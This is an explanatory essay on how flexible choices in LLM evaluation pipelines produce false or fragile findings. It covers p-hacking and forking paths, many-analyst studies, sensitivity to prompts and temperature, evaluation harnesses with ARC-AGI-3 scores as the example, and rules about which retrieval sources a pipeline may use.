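# Researcher degrees of freedom in LLM-based evaluation pipelines

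## How flexible analysis produces false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices researchers can make when collecting, processing, analysing and reporting data. The term comes from psychology, where Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the flexibility that lets honest researchers find effects that do not exist. When a large group of psychologists repeated published experiments from their field in 2015, 36% of the repetitions produced statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) attributes failed replications like these largely to researcher degrees of freedom.

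Any study that uses a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, has the same flexibility. An LLM produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers use LLMs to label documents, stand in for survey respondents and grade the work of other LLMs, and each of these uses adds to the choices a researcher already had.

### One small study and its many versions

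Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new customer-service chatbot, system B, gives better answers than its predecessor, system A. She collects 200 customer questions, puts each one to both systems, and has another language model, called a judge, score every answer from 1 to 10. She subtracts A's score from B's on each question, averages the 200 differences, and tests whether the average differs from zero.

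A researcher who uses an LLM judge to compare two systems, A and B, must make many choices before she has a result. She chooses which model will be the judge, whether the prompt asks for helpfulness or accuracy, and whether it includes a sample of a good answer. She also sets the temperature, which controls how random the judge's choice of words is. If she lets the judge check facts on the web, she must decide which sites it may use. When a reply contains no usable score, she can drop the question or ask again. She can compare average scores or count the questions on which B won. All of these options are reasonable, and a referee would probably accept any of them.

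An LLM pipeline is the full chain from question to reported result in which a language model generates, labels, retrieves, grades or analyses data. A configuration is one complete choice of model, prompt, decoding settings (such as temperature), tools and permitted sources. A specification is a configuration plus the rules for exclusion, scoring and statistical analysis. Three judge models, four prompts, two temperatures and web search on or off make 48 configurations. Adding two ways of treating unusable replies, two ways of scoring and two statistical tests makes 384 specifications, of which a researcher will normally publish one.

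### Significance tests and their errors

A different set of 200 questions would have given different averages, so some difference between A and B will appear by chance even if they are equally good. Researchers usually deal with this by running a significance test. They assume that the two systems are equally good (the null hypothesis), then compute the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption were true. By convention, they call the result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

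A Type I error is a false positive, where she reports a difference between equally good systems. A Type II error is a missed effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, such as one that favours B when A is better, and a Type M error is a significant estimate of the wrong size. Type S and Type M errors are worst when a study is too small to detect the effect reliably. Suppose B is truly better by 0.1 points, and the average difference over 200 questions has a standard error (its typical chance fluctuation) of 0.2 points. The average difference must then exceed about 0.39 points in either direction to be significant. That happens in roughly 8% of attempts, so she misses the real difference in the other 92%. When she gets a significant result, it is at least 3.9 times as large as the true difference, and about one time in eleven it favours the wrong system.

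These probabilities hold only if she fixed the analysis beforehand. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives the desired statistically significant result, then reporting that one. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a pattern found in the data as the hypothesis the study set out to test. For example, if B wins only on questions about refunds, she can write an introduction that justifies a focus on refunds, as though she had planned it.

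### What repeated testing does to the error rate

Suppose again that A and B are equally good. A single test at the 5% level comes out non-significant with probability 0.95. If she runs k tests and they are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, all of them come out non-significant with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. Hence

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^k

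which is 40% for 10 tests and 64% for 20.

Her ten tests would be correlated, because every rewording of the judge's prompt scores the same answers to the same 200 questions. If the sample happens to contain many questions that suit B, every rewording will tend to favour B. Each extra test therefore adds less to the total risk of a false positive than an independent test would. Her overall false positive rate would fall somewhere between 5%, the rate for ten identical tests, and 40%, the rate for ten independent ones.

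Simmons and colleagues simulated how much the false-positive rate is still inflated when tests overlap as they do in real research. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 samples from random numbers with no true effect, starting from two groups of 20 observations. They then counted how often at least one of a set of ordinary analyses reached p < 0.05.

| Freedom that the simulated researcher used | False-positive rate |
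|---|---|
| A. Testing two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| D. Running three conditions and comparing any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

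Three independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 14.3%, but the rate in row A is 9.5% because the two measures and their average are correlated. Even so, combining four mild liberties raises the rate to twelve times its nominal value, and a stricter threshold of p < 0.01 still leaves it at 21.5%. Frequent checking of the data also raises the rate by itself. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after each additional one, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

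The 60.7% figure applies to a researcher who studies effects that do not exist, uses all four freedoms and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. For such a researcher it may be too low, because the simulations left out other common freedoms, such as excluding some participants.

The same three psychologists showed that the problem also occurs with real data. They ran an experiment and got the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger by their dates of birth (p = 0.040). Their first write-up was accurate but incomplete, mentioning only 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for father's age. Their full account disclosed that they had tested 34 students, used a third song, collected about a dozen measures and analyzed the data after every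 ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p rises to 0.33.

The standard remedy for multiple tests is a stricter significance threshold. In the Bonferroni correction, the researcher divides 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5% regardless of how the tests depend on each other. Simmons and colleagues rejected this as a solution to researcher degrees of freedom because nobody can say how many of the available choices contributed to a given finding, and without a fixed rule for counting them, researchers could adjust the correction too. They instead asked researchers to disclose every measure, condition and exclusion.

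### Forking paths without bad intent

Flexible analysis can produce false findings even when researchers are honest. Simmons and colleagues blamed two ordinary conditions, ambiguity about the best analysis and the desire for a significant result. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" at many different cut-offs, from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each cut-off is defensible, so a researcher can easily persuade herself that the one that gave a significant result was the right one.

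Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem. They write the test statistic as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about coding, exclusion and comparison. If she fixes φ before seeing y, as under preregistration (a time-stamped public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analyses before the data exist), the p-value is valid. If she computes T for many values of φ and reports the best, she is fishing. Gelman and Loken think most researchers are in a third situation, forking paths. These researchers compute a single T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data, and would have made other, equally reasonable choices had the data come out differently.

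Gelman and Loken illustrate this with a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when its setting suits their politics, with health care for Democrats and the military for Republicans. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to sort people into parties from a seven-point scale and decide what to do with independents. One hypothesis about the world therefore corresponds to many statistical hypotheses, and the researcher can choose one after looking at the data without feeling that she has searched.

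Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is by definition a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who reports one has to accept questions about what she would have done with such data. They apply this argument to Daryl Bem, a psychologist who had reported evidence for extrasensory perception in students. Bem and two co-authors defended his work by writing that his hypothesis about erotic images was specific and came from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken accept that description of his motives, but the theory could also have explained the opposite result, in which subjects did significantly worse on the erotic pictures.

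The chatbot study has the same structure. The researcher reads some of the judge's scores and notices that the judge favors long answers, and A's answers are longer. She adds a line telling the judge to ignore length, runs the study once and reports one test. The change is sensible, but she might not have looked for a length bias if B had been winning.

Gelman and Loken say multiplicity does the most harm when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy, and would matter little when real differences are large and measurements are precise.

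### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers have also studied flexible analysis outside simulations and thought experiments, by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In an early case, 29 teams tested whether football referees were biased against players with darker skin. They used 29 different models, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) compared the results of 70 teams that analyzed the same brain scans of 108 people. Nearly all the teams had published work using the method. The scans were taken while people decided whether to accept gambles, and each team gave yes-or-no answers to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same workflow. Most teams agreed on four of the hypotheses, with 84% reporting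 a significant result on one and about 6% on the other three. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% reported a significant result. Averaged over all nine, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. At least four teams found a significant result for every hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted a positive finding could have got one by choosing a pipeline that some team had actually used.

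The underlying brain maps agreed better than the yes-or-no answers did, and when the organisers pooled the maps, they found consistent activity for most of the hypotheses. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned continuous results into yes-or-no answers. Some of it was due to error, because at least four teams had specified a model that failed to isolate the effect in question.

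Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) found wider disagreement in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. In their study, 73 teams used identical survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers recorded every step of each team's work, expecting to explain the spread, but the recorded choices explained very little of it.

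Teams may reach different results because the question is vague and they are in effect answering different ones. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025) tested this. It asked 146 teams to estimate how much a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children raised their chance of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, with stricter instructions each time. When teams chose their own approach, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When they were given a research design with exact definitions of the treated and untreated groups, the span was 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions. It fell to 2.4 points when the organisers also supplied cleaned data.

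Most teams were thus fairly close together from the start, though with some extreme outliers, and the final drop in variance was not statistically significant. Sample sizes converged more clearly, with an interquartile range of 295,187 observations in the first round, 29,144 in the second and effectively zero in the third. Data cleaning, which readers of a paper rarely see, explained much of the difference between teams. The researchers' experience had no detectable effect on the estimates.

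All these organisers chose their own datasets, perhaps ones that invited disagreement. The largest recent study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026), avoided that problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and taking one claim from each. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 new analyses of the original data, at least five per claim. Of these analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original paper.

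Agreement on effect size was poorer. Only 34% of the recomputed effects fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, and they tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43 for the published effects. This would be expected if the original researchers had favoured analyses that gave larger effects, a Type M error, although Aczel and colleagues note that the new analysts may have favoured analyses that gave smaller ones. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Large samples gave no visible protection. A bigger sample reduces chance error, but researchers still have to choose between analyses.

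The sample may somewhat overstate how often published conclusions hold up, because it excluded studies whose data the organisers could not obtain or whose results they could not reproduce. The analysts also had the original papers, which could have led them to follow the published method or to try something else. Still, three in four is a reasonable working figure for how often a competent second analyst confirms a published conclusion in these fields. That is much higher than the immigration study alone would suggest, but well below what most readers of a significant result assume.

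### What changes when a language model produces the data

In all of these projects, the teams cleaned and modelled the data differently, but they started from the same brain scans or survey answers. In an LLM pipeline, many of the choices come earlier and change the raw data itself. When the researcher in the chatbot study rewrites the judge's prompt, she gets 400 new scores. A reader who doubts her exclusion rule can apply another to her published scores, but to check another judge prompt the reader has to run the judge again, and the company that provides the model may have changed it since. LLM hacking is the term for wrong conclusions that result from how the language model was configured, whether by intent or by accident.

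Cost used to limit how many versions of a study researchers could try. Vaccaro compares this limit across three kinds of research. Experiments with human participants leave the researcher many choices, but each new attempt means recruiting and paying more people. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Behavioural experiments on LLMs leave many choices and are also cheap to rerun, since another trial takes seconds and costs cents. Running all 384 versions of the chatbot study might take an afternoon. The low cost also makes it practical to run every reasonable specification and report all the results, an approach called multiverse analysis, but it doesn't ensure that researchers do so.

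A search also leaves little evidence. Recruiting a second group of participants usually leaves an ethics file, payment records and assistants who remember it, while a discarded LLM run may leave nothing outside the researcher's own logs. As Vaccaro points out, a paper can report one model without mentioning the others its author tried, or print a prompt without the dozens of drafts before it. A reader of the chatbot study could not tell whether its p-value came from the first judge prompt or the fortieth. The author may not know either if she adjusted the prompt without keeping count, and then she has no value of k to put into the formula.

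## Prompts, models, settings and the surrounding software

In the chatbot study, the researcher configures the judge before it scores any answers. She has to choose the prompt, the model and its version, the temperature, how long the model may reason, and the software that sends the requests and collects the replies.

Each of these choices can change the result because of how an LLM produces text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. Any change to the prompt, even an extra space, shifts those probabilities a little. Usually the same token is still the most probable. When it isn't, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may be completely different.

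### The parts of a prompt

Rewording a judge's prompt can change what the judge measures. "Rate how helpful this answer is" and "rate how well this answer solves the customer's problem" sound alike, but a polite answer that solves nothing could score well on the first and badly on the second. Formatting choices should not change the result, because the task is the same whether the researcher labels the options with letters or numbers, lists them in one order or the other, or asks for a bare score or a full sentence. These choices still shift the judge's output probabilities, because the model has seen each format in different contexts during training.

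She also decides how much guidance to give. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a few labelled examples to anchor the model's decisions, a short role such as "You are an educational expert", and, for complex tasks, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. All three add text that the final answer depends on. Examples show where one category ends and the next begins, but they can also teach the model unintended patterns. If both of her high-scoring examples are long, the model may reward length. A role changes the model's tone and the standard it applies, and step-by-step reasoning can carry an early mistake through to the score.

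Batching is a less visible choice. The researcher can send the judge one answer per request or, more cheaply, twenty at once. In a batch, the judge sees earlier answers and scores when it grades later ones, so it may grade the fifth answer relative to the first four, and the order of the answers can affect the scores. Studies that need several labels for each document also have to choose between requesting them together and requesting them separately. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023), an early test on political documents, compared joint and separate coding of related variables, and also varied the order of the examples and the level of detail in the label descriptions.

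According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), results from the first studies of LLM text annotation suggested that labels could depend on the prompt, but most of the studies did not systematically explore alternatives. Readers of those studies cannot tell whether another sensible prompt would have produced the same labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a standard script that fixes the order and content of a prompt, starting with the model's role and the context of the task. A shared script would leave researchers less room to search for a convenient wording, but any bias in the script would affect every study that used it.

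### Models, versions and reasoning effort

Two models can respond differently to the same prompt because their initial training data and later training differ. Two versions of one model can differ for the same reason, and the researcher may not notice when one replaces the other. Companies often offer a general model name that points to the current version, alongside dated versions that stay fixed while they remain available. If a study reports only the general name, readers can't tell which version produced the data.

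Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download the parameters and keep a copy. The researcher still has to decide where to run the model and at what numerical precision, though a hosting company may make those decisions for her.

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their providers let users set how much. A higher reasoning effort gives the model more room to check its work. The token budget caps how much the model can write, and a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no usable answer. The researcher must then treat this like any other unusable reply, so this seemingly technical setting can determine which questions she excludes.

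### Temperature and top-p

Once the model has scored the possible next tokens, the software has to pick one. It converts the score z of each token i into a probability with

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the judge is about to write its grade, and at T = 1 the probabilities are 0.6 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 6. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The formula has no value at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction always to take the likeliest token, which is known as greedy decoding.

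Top-p removes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales those probabilities and picks a token from the group. With top-p at 0.8, the judge in this example could write 7 or 8 but never 6.

Sampling settings such as temperature can change the expected difference between two systems' scores as well as the noise. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge model gives an answer from system A a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.45, and gives an answer from system B the same scores with the probabilities reversed. The expected difference is 0.1 points. At temperature zero, the judge always gives A a 7 and B an 8, so the difference is a full point.

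Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make their runs repeatable. This removes the deliberate randomness, but outputs can still vary because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of addition and therefore the last digits of each token's score. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied, in which case it can swap their ranking and may change the rest of the reply. Long replies contain more near-ties, so they are more likely to diverge.

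Even if every run returns the same label, that label could still be fragile. If a judge gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.51 and "unacceptable" 0.49, greedy decoding returns "acceptable" every time, and the researcher sees perfect agreement. Sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1 would show that the two labels are almost equally likely. A slightly different prompt could reverse the label on every run.

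### Replicability and robustness

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust if other reasonable choices of model, version or prompt lead to similar findings on the same data. Some disciplines use "reproducible" for the first property. The 0.51 label is replicable but not robust. A result can also be robust without being exactly replicable, for instance if individual labels change from run to run but the conclusion holds under every model.

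Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite a 2024 study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. They also varied more than human crowd workers' labels, except for those from a copy of the open-weight model Llama that the researchers ran on their own machines, which varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several language models with a single pool of workers, which will naturally vary less than a collection of different models. Nobody knows how much the human labels would vary if a new group of research assistants produced them each month.

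They also suggest that researchers run the same configuration many times and report the centre and spread of the results. A replication then succeeds if it recovers the same distribution, even if individual outputs differ. This is a sensible standard for systems whose output can vary between identical runs. But it applies only to replicability, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera are clear that a perfectly stable measure can be consistently wrong. Running one prompt a hundred times also doesn't show how the results would change with a different prompt.

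### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Sclar and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023, when they reported that formatting changes alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is a maximum from a generation of models that researchers now rarely use, so it is a poor guide to how much formatting affects current models.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. Many multiple-choice evaluations use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and takes the highest, without checking a full reply. A prompt that makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is" can distort those probabilities even when the full reply would have been correct. Other evaluations search the reply for an exact pattern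 and mark a right answer wrong if it has an unexpected form.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the replies with conventional methods, where these existed, and also with an LLM judge that compared each reply with the correct answer. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open-weight models more consistent. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

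This is strong evidence that poor scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity. On a set of mathematics problems, a careful rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings just as stable as the judge's. Using a judge also adds choices, which belong to the grading stage. Some sensitivity remained even with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of replies. The verdict varied across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. They used greedy decoding throughout, so sampling at a higher temperature cannot explain the changes. The average score held steady largely because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

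*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. It altered questions from standard benchmarks without changing the correct answer, by adding typos and stray spaces, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines, adding personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrasing. In checks by an LLM judge, and by human experts for the riskiest changes, 99.8% of the cases examined kept all the crucial information. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

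| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures describe the worst change in each group, so a typical change has a smaller effect. The first column also has little to do with researcher choices, since few researchers leave typos in their prompts, although the documents they give a model may contain many. Padding, personas and paraphrases are closer to what researchers vary. With these changes, Claude Opus 4.5 loses less than 2 points, GPT-5 loses up to about 6, and small open-weight models can lose far more. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude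 Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but reduced its loss under word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues tested new wordings and answer formats, and found small effects on average scores once the scoring was sound. Romanou and colleagues also found small effects from paraphrasing, except on GPT-5, and the large losses they measured came mostly from typos and padding. Some of the padding effect may be the format failures that Hua and colleagues describe, because the models had to reply with only an answer letter. However, both teams used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues say may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Prompts written by different researchers would probably vary more.

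The alterations affected comparisons between models more than the averages. A single alteration changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, even between two nearly tied models, but a researcher's claim that one model beats another may depend on a gap that small.

A seemingly harmless alteration might still change the content of a question, in which case a different answer would not be a model error. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, where models advise on what care a patient needs, addressed this by comparing only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage question fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient's description took on an uncertain tone. A Qwen model's accuracy on another question fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the language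 became more colourful. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the method is good, and the result matters to anyone who writes test cases because the style of a vignette is also a researcher's choice.

### Small averages and large worst cases

The same data can make the choice of prompt look unimportant or dangerous, depending on how its effect is measured. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on one benchmark, and the model scores 80% with 19 of them and 30% with the last. Differences between prompts then account for only about 7% of the total variance in right and wrong answers, and nearly all of the rest comes from differences between questions. Yet a researcher who used only the last prompt would report a score 50 points lower than with any of the others.

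Changing the prompt can also change individual results without moving the average. Suppose that two prompts both score 80%, but the model answers 10% of the questions correctly only under the first and another 10% only under the second. A fifth of the individual results then depend on the prompt. Romanou and colleagues count such reversals in their measure of prompt sensitivity, which would be 31% of the variance in this example. This helps to explain how they can attribute up to half of the variance in an open-weight model's results, and over a quarter in a commercial model's, to altered prompts when most average losses are much smaller. Their shares are upper limits because they ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs.

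A researcher who picks one reasonable prompt and keeps it will usually get a result near the average. If she tries twenty and reports the one that suits her, she can get the extreme, so the range is a better measure of her freedom than the average. If she needs the individual labels for a later analysis, a stable average is not enough, because the labels can still change from prompt to prompt.

The effect of one choice can also depend on another. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in a row to one small model, accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark fell by as much as 45%, far more than either alteration caused alone. The result also depended on which alteration came first. Testing one choice at a time would miss losses like these.

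### The harness and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness is the software around a model in an evaluation: the system prompt, tools, agent loop, retries and time limits. In the agent loop, the model repeatedly takes an action and receives the result. In a task with hundreds of steps, the harness determines what is still in the model's input at step 300, which can matter more than anything in the original prompt.

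The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The score depends on how efficiently a model solves the games compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI looked into why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI employees, reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

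OpenAI changed both features. Its harness kept the reasoning and replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long, a step known as compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI also measured its limit in tokens where the official harness used characters, though OpenAI considers the two nearly equivalent for this kind of text.

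OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests later showed an even larger gap. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's next model under two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features the model's developer designed for it. Both conditions used games from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

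| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The table also shows an interaction between reasoning effort and the harness. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points on the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter. A researcher who tested only the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters.

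The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.9% score to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived. That score and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses as well as different models. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a large improvement.

The pattern continued in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, the first perfect score on the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this run used the adapter and that the same model scored 70.3% on the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 97.5% to 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% on the Standard harness, the highest of any model, and 97.7% in ARC Prize's list, evidently with its adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore leads Claude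 Fable 5.2 by about 2 points in ARC Prize's list but trails it by about 10 on the Standard harness, so either company could truthfully advertise its model as the better one.

OpenAI argues that an evaluation should use the settings that customers get, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. ARC Prize argues that only a shared setup without provider-specific settings, such as its Standard harness, allows a fair comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize repeated this argument in reply to OpenAI's July results. The adapter is the better guide to what a product can do, while the Standard harness shows how models compare on the same software, although that software can still put a model at a disadvantage if it was trained for a different setup. ARC Prize now reports both results, with labels, which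 is better than having either side choose.

Labelling the harness leaves other choices open. For each new model, ARC Prize sets the reasoning levels and token limits, and it keeps tools such as code execution off unless it states otherwise. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the GPT-6 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000. It runs each setting once. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and a single run at each level cannot show whether that difference would recur.

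## Rules about which sources a pipeline may use

If the judge in the chatbot study can check facts on the web, its scores also depend on what it reads. In retrieval, software sends a query to a search engine or a fixed collection of documents (a corpus), receives a ranked list, and copies some of the results into the model's input for it to answer from. A search agent repeats this process, with the model writing each new query after reading the previous results.

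Source rules state which documents or websites a pipeline may search, admit, trust or cite, and which prevail when they conflict. The researcher has to settle:

- which corpus or search engine the pipeline uses
- how recent a document may be
- which websites the pipeline must use or avoid
- how many documents the model sees, in what order, and how much of each
- what a document must contain to count as relevant (the inclusion criteria)
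- which source prevails when two disagree

Some of these rules are in the prompt. *OpenFC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, gives its model a cutoff date for evidence and a separate verdict for cases where credible sources disagree. Other rules are default settings of the search tool, and a researcher may never look at them.

### One claim, two verdicts

In an invented example, a customer asks how long she has to return headphones she bought in December. System A answers 60 days and system B answers 30. The retailer's returns page says 30 days, but a newspaper reported last week that the retailer had extended the limit to 60 days for December purchases.

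One researcher lets the judge use only the retailer's own website, because newspapers sometimes get such details wrong. Her judge marks B right and A wrong. Another researcher also allows established news outlets and has the judge go by the most recent source, because companies are often slow to update their pages. His judge reaches the opposite verdict. Both rule sets are defensible, but if many of the 200 questions concern recent policy changes, the choice between them could decide which system wins. The date of the run matters too, because both rule sets would give 60 days as the answer once the retailer updated its page.

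### The search tool

A retriever is the software that selects and ranks documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of retriever matters. It paired 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents, so that the team could change the retriever and keep everything else the same. BM25, an old and simple method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts texts into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's, so it can match meaning without shared words.

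| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 as the retriever and loses to both with the other retriever. These are 2025 models and newer ones would score differently, but the reversal shows that a ranking of search agents can depend on a retriever that none of the companies being compared chose. The amount of text the agents can read also matters. They saw only the first 512 tokens of each of five results, and when Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

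No retriever is best for every task. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, found BM25 much stronger on questions with short answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every model the same commercial search engine because results depend heavily on the tool. This makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might still change with another engine.

### Wikipedia or the open web

Automated fact-checking offers the most direct comparisons of sources because researchers can check the same claims against different collections. In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) changed only the retrieval stage and found that PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, worked better for specialised medical claims, while Wikipedia worked better for everyday health questions.

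Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, extended the comparison to political claims and five language models. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, when the pipeline searched for both the claim and its opposite.

| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (biomedical) | 44.3% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| PubHealth (health) | 35.3% | 32.4% | 55.9% |
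| AVeriTeC (social and political) | 34.0% | 27.3% | 44.4% |
| LIAR (political) | 25.6% | 20.3% | 41.5% |

On LIAR, switching from Wikipedia to Google raised every model's accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while the five models differed by less than 4 points when all used Google. When evidence from all three sources was merged, Llama's accuracy was 32.0%, well below its result with Google alone.

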